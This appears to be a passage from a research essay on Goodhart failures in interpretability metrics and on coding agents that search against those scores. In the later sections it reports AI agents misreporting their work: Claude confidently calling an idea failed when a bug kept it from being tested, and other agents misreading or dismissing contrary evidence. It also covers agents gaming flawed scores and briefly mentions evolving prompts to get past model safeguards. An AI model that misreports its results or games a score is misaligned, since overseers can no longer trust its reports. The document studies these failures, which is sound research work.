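Cancelling errors can make even a poor circuit look faithful, so cancellation does not seem purely extremal, although a circuit is more likely to benefit from it when an algorithm has compared thousands of candidates. Suppose four parts of a model contribute to the logit difference: P adds 3, Q adds 2, X adds 4 and Y subtracts 4, which gives the full model a total of 5.

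| Circuit | Logit difference | Plain ratio |
|---|---|---|
| P and Y | −1 | −20% |
| P, Y and X (adds a missing part) | 3 | 60% |
| P alone (deletes a real part) | 3 | 60% |

In the circuit with P and Y, deleting Y improves the score exactly as much as adding X does. It also makes the circuit smaller, which most searches favor. The harmful change therefore improves the score even when the score is well below its maximum, so the failure is causal by the same rule as hollow tests in software.

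The extremal label could still fit if, as is plausible, most improvements early in a search come from adding or keeping important parts, and cancellation matters only near the end. One could test this by stopping a search at intervals and ablating random subsets of the excluded parts each time. If the damage from ablation fell at first and then rose while faithfulness kept improving, there would be a turning point after all.

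A high faithfulness score can mislead even when the circuit did not come from a search method. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) examined the IOI circuit found by hand, which had a normalized faithfulness of 0.956 under mean ablation but reproduced only 15.2 per cent of the model's errors. That circuit and the circuits from three search methods all preserved at least 97.3 per cent of the model's correct choices but at most 41.7 per cent of its errors. A circuit that always named the right person would preserve every correct choice and none of the errors. A circuit can therefore score well on faithfulness based on the average logit difference by doing the task well, even where the model does it badly.

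### Ablation dependence

A faithfulness score that changes with the ablation is the hardest case to classify, because several different problems have the same symptom.

Sometimes the score is merely undefined. A circuit's faithfulness has no numerical value until someone chooses an ablation. In the earlier worked example, one circuit's plain ratio depended on the replacement value, though nobody had optimized anything and no relationship had collapsed. Stating the choice of ablation solves the problem.

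The formula can also become unstable after that choice. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), the empty circuit scored almost the same as the full model on one variant of a task, so computing normalized faithfulness meant dividing by nearly zero. Sampling alone could make two estimates for the same circuit differ by about 122 percentage points. If the full model's logit difference is 2.0 and the empty circuit's is 1.9, an error of 0.1 in measuring the circuit's logit difference shifts its score by 100 percentage points. The score would be this unstable even if nobody used it to choose a circuit.

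Choosing the ablation because it gives a high score is a causal failure. In the worked example, switching from zero to mean ablation raises the score from 50 to 83 per cent without changing the circuit. For a reader, the failure is adversarial if the researcher wanted to make the circuit look good.

The remaining distortion occurs under a fixed, stated ablation. It is not extremal, even though the replaced inputs can be abnormal, because in extremal Goodhart the candidate's *score* is extreme. Zero ablation creates abnormal inputs whether a circuit scores 30 or 99 per cent, so accepting a lower score would not make the inputs normal.

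Abnormal values do not explain all the errors either. Geng and colleagues compared published circuits with altered versions of the same size. For IOI, mean ablation misranked 33.9 per cent of these pairs and zero ablation 3.9 per cent. For acronyms, the figures were 15.8 and 5.8 per cent. Resampling also misranks circuits, even though it uses values the model really produces. Restoring some of the original signals corrected nearly all the selected errors under each of the three ablations, so this test cannot show which ablation distorts most.

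The results show no consistent turning point. On the Python documentation task, zero ablation misranked 23 of 30 altered circuits against the published one after a single swap, and none after swaps of three-quarters of the edges. On Greater-Than, it misranked 26 of 30 after swaps of half the edges and 20 of 30 after three-quarters. These experiments varied distance from the published circuit, not search strength, but they show that the errors can occur close to a circuit researchers already trust.

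Regressional Goodhart seems the best label when researchers choose among finished circuits by faithfulness score. The score depends on how well a circuit matches the model and on how well it tolerates replaced inputs, so selection favours both. Measuring again with the same ablation will not reveal the error, because the circuit's tolerance stays the same.

Searching for circuits that do well under one ablation can make the failure causal, because the search can swap parts that the model uses for parts that tolerate that ablation. In Mueller and colleagues' results, searching with counterfactual resampling looked better only when the test also used it. This is only weak evidence, because the two tests involved different models.

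### The verdicts

| Failure | Deciding test | Verdict | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 below its true value | Mix features at the true L0 and below it. Reconstruction improves only below. | Extremal | High on synthetic data, medium on language models |
| Hedging in a narrow SAE | Tilt a latent in a poor SAE and in a good one. Reconstruction improves in both. | Causal | Medium |
| Matching Pursuit | Strengthen one encoder in steps. Features seem to improve, then get worse. | Extremal within one kind of encoder, regressional between designs | Low |
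| Absorption | Weaken the sparsity penalty. Absorption still pays. | Causal with an L1 penalty, unsettled for TopK and BatchTopK | High with L1 |
| Low dead-latent count | Raise biases until every latent fires once. The features do not improve. | Causal | High for this trick, medium for other methods |
| High autointerp scores on random networks | Score a null baseline before anyone optimizes. It already does well. | Poor measure from the start, causal if a designer exploits it | High |
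| Picking the best of several similar SAEs | Repeat the training. The winner changes. | Regressional | High |
| SCR with 500 latents deleted | Compare with known features. The correlation is negative. | Not a Goodhart failure | Medium |
| Cancellation in circuits | Delete a real part from a poor circuit. The score can rise. | Causal | Low to medium |
| Unstated ablation | State it. The score then has a definite value. | Undefined, not a Goodhart failure | High |
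| Ablation chosen for its score | Change the ablation and keep the circuit. The score rises. | Causal | High |
| Distortion under a fixed ablation | Compare circuits that no search produced. Misranking still occurs. | Regressional when choosing, possibly causal under search | Low |

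## Automated search against interpretability scores

Coding agents can now run interpretability experiments with little supervision. An agent changes an SAE or a circuit, checks the score and tries again. It can try hundreds of designs where a human researcher might try ten, so it is more likely to find one that scores well by exploiting a flaw in the metric.

### Claude's search on SynthSAEBench

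In the post *letting claude do autonomous research to improve saes*, Chanin describes giving this job to Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.6. The goal was to raise firing F1 and MCC on SynthSAEBench-16k, the synthetic data with 16,384 known features. Training one SAE on this data takes about 20 minutes on a single GPU. On each pass of a loop, Claude chose an idea, wrote the code, ran the experiment and wrote a report. Chanin occasionally edited the instructions, mostly to add or remove ideas.

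The best earlier SAE, a Matryoshka design, had an F1 of 0.88 and an MCC of 0.78. Claude raised F1 to 0.95 overnight and to 0.97 within another day. That equals the average F1 of simple classifiers trained on the true labels, which Chanin had regarded as a ceiling. MCC rose to 0.84. The final SAE combined five changes:

| Change | Origin |
|---|---|
| Start training with more active latents and gradually reduce the number | An option in Chanin's code that Claude tried unprompted |
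| Stop the middle Matryoshka sets from influencing the latents of smaller sets | An option in Chanin's code, with a hint from Chanin |
| Correct the encoder's first guess once (LISTA) | Claude, adapting a 2010 paper |
| Give slightly more weight to samples with large errors | Claude, adapting a paper on rare concepts |
| Assign latents to Matryoshka sets by how often they fire | Chanin's idea, which Claude implemented |

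The first change fits Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's earlier finding that starting with L0 too low does lasting damage, while starting too high does not.

MCC had less room to rise than its scale suggests. Chanin trained a decoder with 4,096 latents on the true feature strengths, which effectively gave it a perfect encoder, but the MCC was still only about 0.87. The oracle built by hand from the true directions scores 1.0, and the difference probably comes from hedging. Better encoders can't close this gap, and Chanin doubts that an SAE of this size could exceed 0.87 without a new kind of reconstruction loss.

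### The LISTA encoder

The change that most impressed Chanin came from an older field called sparse coding, which starts with a known dictionary and looks for the few entries that best rebuild a given input. A standard method, ISTA, begins with a guess f and repeatedly corrects it:

f ← S(f + η W_decᵀ (x − W_dec f))

The inner brackets contain the residual, which is what the current guess fails to rebuild. ISTA measures how far the residual points along each dictionary direction, adds a fraction η of that to f, and applies S, which shrinks every value and sets small ones to zero. LISTA, from 2010, replaces the fixed matrices with learned ones so that it needs fewer steps. According to *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026), LISTA takes 10 to 20 steps to match a fast version of ISTA that needs more than 100.

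*Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) shows that an ordinary SAE encoder has the same form as LISTA with a single step. It therefore seems reasonable to expect a second step to help. Claude's version makes a first guess with a BatchTopK encoder and corrects it once:

h = W_enc (x − b_dec) + b_enc, and f = BatchTopK(h)

r = x − b_dec − W_dec f

h′ = h + 0.3 W_enc r, and f′ = BatchTopK(h′)

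Suppose two latents have directions of length 1 with a cosine of 0.3, each latent's encoder and decoder directions are the same, and the offsets are zero. If only the first feature is present, at strength 1, the first guess is 1 for the correct latent and 0.3 for the false one. The residual is then −0.3 times the second direction. The correction lowers the correct latent to 0.97 and the false one to 0.21, reductions of 3 and 30 per cent, so BatchTopK is more likely to drop the false latent.

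One correction worked best, and stronger encoders seemed to overfit, as Matching Pursuit did. Using more than three corrections, learning η, or giving each step separate encoder weights raised explained variance but made the latents track the true features less well.

Extra steps may also have done badly because of how the residual was calculated. In the pseudocode in Chanin's post, each step subtracts the latest reconstruction from the previous residual, whereas ISTA subtracts it from the original activation. The two are identical for a single step. But if the first two reconstructions are both accurate, the second residual is close to −x instead of zero, and the correction shrinks latents that were already right. The code that Claude ran may differ from the pseudocode, and training may partly compensate. It would be worth repeating the experiment with the standard residual before blaming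 the extra steps themselves.

### A second search on the same benchmark

In the comments under the post, another researcher reported giving a group of Claude agents the same task two weeks earlier. Their solution reached an F1 of 0.989. It runs after training and checks whether each active latent is needed, using the score

score_j = r · w_j + f_j ‖w_j‖²

This score is the residual's component along latent j's direction if latent j were removed. The method sets latents that score below a threshold to zero. In the example with a cosine of 0.3, the correct latent scores 0.91 and the false one scores exactly 0, so the method removes the false one. On the benchmark, it removed about a third of all active latents.

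The F1 of 0.989 shows that an F1 above 0.97 is possible. Each simple classifier detects one feature at a time, while this check can take into account that another latent already explains the same part of the activation. But it leaves the decoder directions unchanged, so it can't improve MCC. The researcher had not tried it on a language model.

### Did the gains transfer to language models?

Chanin tried to confirm Claude's improvements on language models, but the results were inconclusive. The LISTA encoder seemed to break at η = 0.3, the value that had worked best on synthetic data. With a smaller η, any effect was too small to distinguish from noise. SAEBench scores often moved in opposite directions, for instance with TPP rising while SCR fell. Chanin estimates that testing one change properly, with several seeds and L0 values, can easily cost more than $1,000 in computing.

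Apparently no one has published a later test of Claude's encoder on a language model. The nearest evidence, in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026), is about other SAEs with stronger encoders. On Gemma-2-2B, Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstructed activations better than ordinary ones but did worse on sparse probing and took much longer to train. In the paper's controlled experiments, replacing a finished SAE's encoder with a fast version of ISTA did not close the gap in feature recovery, which suggests that the gap came from the dictionary. This result is less relevant to Claude's encoder, which trains together with its dictionary.

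Chanin suspects that some of the improvement is specific to the one synthetic model that Claude worked on. This seems likely, because nothing in the search favored changes that would also work elsewhere. The failure at η = 0.3 is what one would expect from an extremal Goodhart failure, but it is not strong evidence of one, because a setting can also fail on a language model for more ordinary reasons, such as activations of a different size.

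Claude's reports were also less reliable than its scores. In one experiment, a bug kept the code from testing the idea, but Claude confidently reported that the idea did not work. It found the bug only after Chanin told it to check whether the code was running. Claude also tended to keep building on its first successes instead of trying something different.

### Picking the best of many noisy scores

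Another commenter on Chanin's post had worked on *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), in which an automated search had optimised for noise. The commenter suspected that many reported gains from automated research are noise, since agents can try far more ideas than people can. In a well-known example, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy built a loop to improve language model training, and its last "improvement" was a change of random seed. Chanin agreed that the SAE experiment had probably produced some false gains too, but thought the method was still worthwhile if even 10 per cent of the results were real insights.

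It is possible to estimate how much a search gains from noise alone. Suppose an agent tries n variants that are all equally good, and each score has independent, normally distributed noise. The best score will then be above the true value by about

- 1.5 standard deviations for n = 10
- 2.5 for n = 100
- 3.2 for n = 1,000

Trying a hundred times as many variants only about doubles the false gain, so the noise in the score matters more than the length of the search. Using the noise that Chanin measured by scoring one SAE five times, the best of 100 equally good variants would appear to improve by these amounts:

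| Score | False gain | As a share of the mean |
|---|---|---|
| TPP (N = 50) | 0.053 | 56% |
| SCR (N = 10) | 0.020 | 12% |
| Autointerp | 0.010 | 1.2% |
| sae-probes (k = 5) | 0.005 | 0.6% |

An agent that optimized TPP could therefore report an improvement of more than half without having improved anything.

In practice, variants differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is real. Suppose their true scores have a standard deviation of 0.005. On TPP, the top scorer among 100 variants would appear to beat the average by 0.054, but only 0.003 of that would be real. On sae-probes, 0.012 of an apparent 0.014 lead would be real.

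Noise is unlikely to explain most of Claude's gain in F1. One GPU could train about 100 SAEs in a day and a half. For noise alone to raise the best F1 among them from 0.88 to 0.97, its standard deviation would have to be about 0.036, which seems far too high for a score based on known features and unlimited data. Some of the smaller gains may be noise, though. Chanin describes the extra weight on samples with large errors as a very minor improvement, and an agent that keeps every change that raises the score will keep some that have no real effect.

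Choosing scores only for their low noise is risky for another reason. In Chanin's comparison of four close variants of one SAE design, only 7 of 34 measures distinguished the variants better than chance, and four of those seven were reconstruction measures. On a language model, an agent making small changes would get its clearest signal from reconstruction, which can improve while the features get worse.

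### Searches that kept a test set

Kramár and colleagues wanted probes that read the activations of Google's Gemini and detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They searched for designs with AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the versions that score best. They scored each of the about 2,500 designs it tried on a validation set, then tested two of them on reserved prompts, including kinds the search had never used.

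The search reduced weighted test error from 3.53 per cent for the original probe to 2.53 per cent for the final AlphaEvolve design, which was about as good as the best design the researchers made themselves. But test error improved less than validation error had suggested. The researchers attributed a large early drop in validation error to "climbing randomness", in which some random seeds happened to suit the metric. They reduced the problem by training each design with several seeds during the search.

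Part of the gain from selecting the best random seed can be real. Kramár and colleagues also trained each of their main probe designs with 100 seeds and kept the seed with the lowest validation error. The chosen seed usually had a lower test error than the median seed, by 0.3 percentage points in the median case. A lucky seed can therefore produce a better probe, but it doesn't show whether the design is better. Changing the design had a much larger effect, with median-seed test errors ranging from 6.4 per cent for a basic linear probe to 2.5 per cent for the best design.

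Reserved data also limited the claims that researchers could make in *Pando* (2026), a benchmark of 720 language models trained to make yes-or-no decisions by known rules. An interpretability agent sees ten decisions and some information from inside the model, and tries to work out the rule. The researchers had Claude Code improve this agent for about 25 hours, at a cost of about $600. It tried 78 variants, using only models that decide whether to buy a car. These are the gains over the best existing method, in percentage points:

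| Test | Accuracy | F1 for finding the relevant fields |
|---|---|---|
| Car purchases (used in the search) | 2.0 | 4.9 |
| Other decisions | 1.4 | 3.0 |
| Models with misleading explanations | 0.8 | 1.9 |

The gains are smaller on models that the search did not use, as expected if some gains came from noise or over-specialization. The accuracy gains are all within the margin of error, so this pattern is uncertain. Claude Code also tried SAE latents as a source of information and discarded them. In a separate test, scores based on SAE latents were no better than chance at identifying which fields affected a decision.

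A held-out test set is most useful when researchers know the right answers. Kramár and colleagues had labelled attacks, and *Pando* had known rules. An SAE trained on a language model has no such labels, so testing it on new text can show that its TPP score was due to chance but not that TPP measures the wrong thing.

*Agentic-imodels* (Singh, Tan and colleagues, 2026) optimized a score closer to autointerp. Coding agents designed models that predict one column of a table from the others. To score a model's interpretability, GPT-4o read a printed description of it and answered questions such as what it would predict for a given input. The agents saw the results of 43 tests. The researchers held out another 157 to check whether an agent had simply written the answers into the description. One evolved model passed 71 per cent of the held-out tests, while an existing model with slightly better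 predictions passed 17 per cent.

The reserved tests make memorized answers an unlikely explanation, but they do not rule out a style of description that happens to suit GPT-4o, which answered the questions in both sets. Singh and colleagues therefore also gave the evolved models to four other data-analysis agents, whose scores on a separate benchmark rose by 8 to 73 per cent. This is better evidence because the task was different, although GPT-4o also judged those results.

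### Agents that choose latents

Tan, He and colleagues (2026), in *SAEScientist-Bench*, tested agents on a smaller part of SAE research. Each agent had to find the best latent for a concept, such as Portuguese text, among 131,072 latents in an SAE for Gemma-2-9B. It could write its own texts and see which latents fired on them. Afterwards, the researchers scored its choice on texts and prompts that the agent had not seen. One score measured how well the latent separated the concept from similar texts, and another measured how well it steered the model towards the concept. They compared ten agents with latents chosen by experts:

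| | Best agent | Expert latents |
|---|---|---|
| Separating the concept | 92.9 | 98.9 |
| Steering | 31.5 | 57.8 |

The agents could measure firing during the search but not steering. As one would expect from selecting on a proxy, the latents they chose did well on firing and much worse on steering. But the comparison with the expert latents is somewhat unfair, because some of those came from public presets for steering. The fairest way to measure the effect of the missing feedback would be to let the agents test steering too.

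Some agents also misread their own results. Claude Opus 5 submitted a "Portuguese" latent that fired at 3.81 on its Portuguese text and 4.50 on the English translation. Steering with the latent had no effect. GLM-5.2 chose a latent for clinical symptoms that fired strongly on a medical history with no symptoms in it, and dismissed this as negligible in its report. Reserved tests caught both errors, which a researcher reading only the agents' conclusions could have missed.

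### A learned search for circuits

*MechRL* applies reinforcement learning to circuits. Instead of running a new search for every behaviour, it trains one policy (a network that chooses actions) to prune GPT-2 small. The policy starts with the 3,000 edges that EAP-IG ranks highest for a behaviour. At each step it can delete 1, 3, 10 or 30 edges, delete all the remaining edges from one component, or stop. The reward depends on the circuit's faithfulness f and its number of edges k:

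f = 1 − KL(circuit) / KL(empty circuit)

Φ = w (1 − k/3,000) − λ max(0, τ − f)

reward = Φ after the step − Φ before it

The first part of Φ rewards small circuits. The second is a large penalty if faithfulness falls below a target τ, set slightly below the faithfulness of all 3,000 edges together. Raising faithfulness above τ does not increase the reward, so the pressure on faithfulness is limited, while the pressure to delete edges is not.

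This reward allows cancellation, as in the earlier example where X adds 4 to the logit difference and Y subtracts 4. Deleting X alone causes a large penalty, but deleting Y next restores faithfulness and brings a reward that offsets the penalty. Apart from a discount for later steps, the rewards add up to the final Φ minus the starting Φ, so the policy gains by deleting both. There is no evidence that the policy learned to do this.

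It trained on 12 behaviours, four versions each of IOI, Greater-Than and Python documentation. On seven new behaviours, without further training, its circuits had between 480 and 1,175 edges and a faithfulness of at least 0.83. After a short extra training run on each, they had 290 to 700 edges and a faithfulness of at least 0.89.

ACDC still found smaller circuits on nine of the ten behaviours compared. Running the trained policy takes about 2,500 passes through GPT-2, compared with an average of about 8,300 for ACDC, but training it took roughly 600,000. The policy would have to be run on about 100 new behaviours before it saved computation overall. With the extra training run, it would never do so, because that run alone takes about 40,000 passes per behaviour. The paper acknowledges this and presents the result as evidence that a policy can learn a reusable way of finding circuits.

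A high reward could come from exploiting the faithfulness score, so *MechRL* makes three further checks on the circuits for new behaviours:

- **Recovery of known parts.** For six of the behaviours, earlier researchers had named the components involved. The circuits included 42 of those 44 components.
- **Necessity.** Ablating the circuit reduced faithfulness to between −0.05 and 0.04.
- **Specificity.** Random circuits of the same size had a faithfulness of about 0.

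Recovery is the most valuable check because people found the 44 components without using this reward. But it doesn't penalize a circuit for including other components. The full model would recover all 44, and a circuit with several hundred edges could easily touch many of GPT-2 small's 156 attention heads and MLP blocks. A stricter check would also count how many other components the circuit includes.

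The other two checks are easier to pass. A circuit that wrongly leaves out X and Y would probably pass both. Recovery would expose it only if someone had already named the components that X and Y connect.

*MechRL* also compared its circuits with the same number of top-ranked EAP-IG edges. The policy's circuit was at least as faithful on nine of ten behaviours. This baseline is harder to beat than random edges, and the result shows that the policy learned something beyond the ranking it started with. But the comparison uses the same faithfulness score, so it cannot show whether the policy exploited that score.

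### Safeguards and what they cost

The right safeguard depends on the kind of failure, and using the wrong one can waste a lot of computation. Retraining an SAE ten times won't reveal absorption, because each new SAE will absorb features too. For a search over 100 SAEs on SynthSAEBench, which takes about 33 GPU-hours at 20 minutes each, some possible safeguards would cost:

| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | Extra SAEs | Extra GPU-hours |
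|---|---|---|---|
| Train every variant five times | Noise | 400 | 133 |
| Retrain only the ten best, five times each | Noise | 50 | 17 |
| Train every variant on four more synthetic models | Extremal | 400 | 133 |
| Train three null baselines for each of five finalists | Causal | 15 | 5 |

Retraining only the best variants is usually enough to correct for noise. Their new scores are not inflated by selection in the first round, although a good variant with an unlucky first score may already have been eliminated. Rescoring the same SAE takes less compute but removes only the noise in the scoring, so a claim about a design also needs new training seeds. Fresh data helps if the agent has adapted to particular examples. *The Agentic Scientist* (Lange, Grillotti and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that checks, before a search begins, that the search score and the final score use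 separate data. If someone changes a design after looking at the reserved data, that data becomes part of the search.

Researchers can also use a simulation to check in advance whether noise will be a problem. Kramár and colleagues simulated a simplified search in which each new program had a random true improvement and a random measurement error. This takes almost no compute and shows whether extra seeds are worth running.

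Catching extremal failures requires a wider range of test models. Chanin plans to build a set of synthetic models with different properties, and a commenter suggested having a second Claude look for realistic settings in which the new SAE fails. These tests should expose a design that depends on one particular hierarchy or pattern of correlations, but not a flawed assumption that all the synthetic models share, such as that every feature is a linear direction.

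Limiting optimization pressure also helps, but it gives up real gains. If the score were perfect, the best of 100 variants would be about 2.5 standard deviations above average, while one chosen at random from the top ten would be about 1.7 above. The right limit is also hard to find. On synthetic data, Claude could have stopped adding correction steps when F1 began to fall, but nobody can calculate F1 against the true features of a language model. Even the best setting on synthetic data, one correction with η = 0.3, did not seem to work on a language model.

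Stopping early does not help with causal failures, because the harmful change can raise the score from the first attempt. Kramár and colleagues saw such a failure when they used AlphaEvolve to write prompts that get past a model's safeguards. The score counted a missing response as a success, so some of the evolved prompts were long enough to crash the servers. They changed the score to count a missing response as a failure.

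Null baselines, such as the three partly frozen SAEs from Korznikov and colleagues, can reveal some of these problems before a search starts. But a design can outscore all three because of absorption, so researchers also need a measure that the same shortcut does not improve. For absorption, they could check how often a general latent fails to activate when its concept is present. For circuits, they could ablate random subsets of the components excluded from the circuit.

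The agent should not see this second measure during the search, or it becomes another target. But if the measure is hidden, the agent may spend days on a design that fails the final test. Kramár and colleagues therefore started with a short run, compared the optimized score with others that AlphaEvolve was not optimizing, and fixed the setup before starting a longer run. They warn that this takes a lot of work. On language models, the second measure will usually be another imperfect proxy, and at more than $1,000 per change, few researchers could afford to use it on everything an agent finds.
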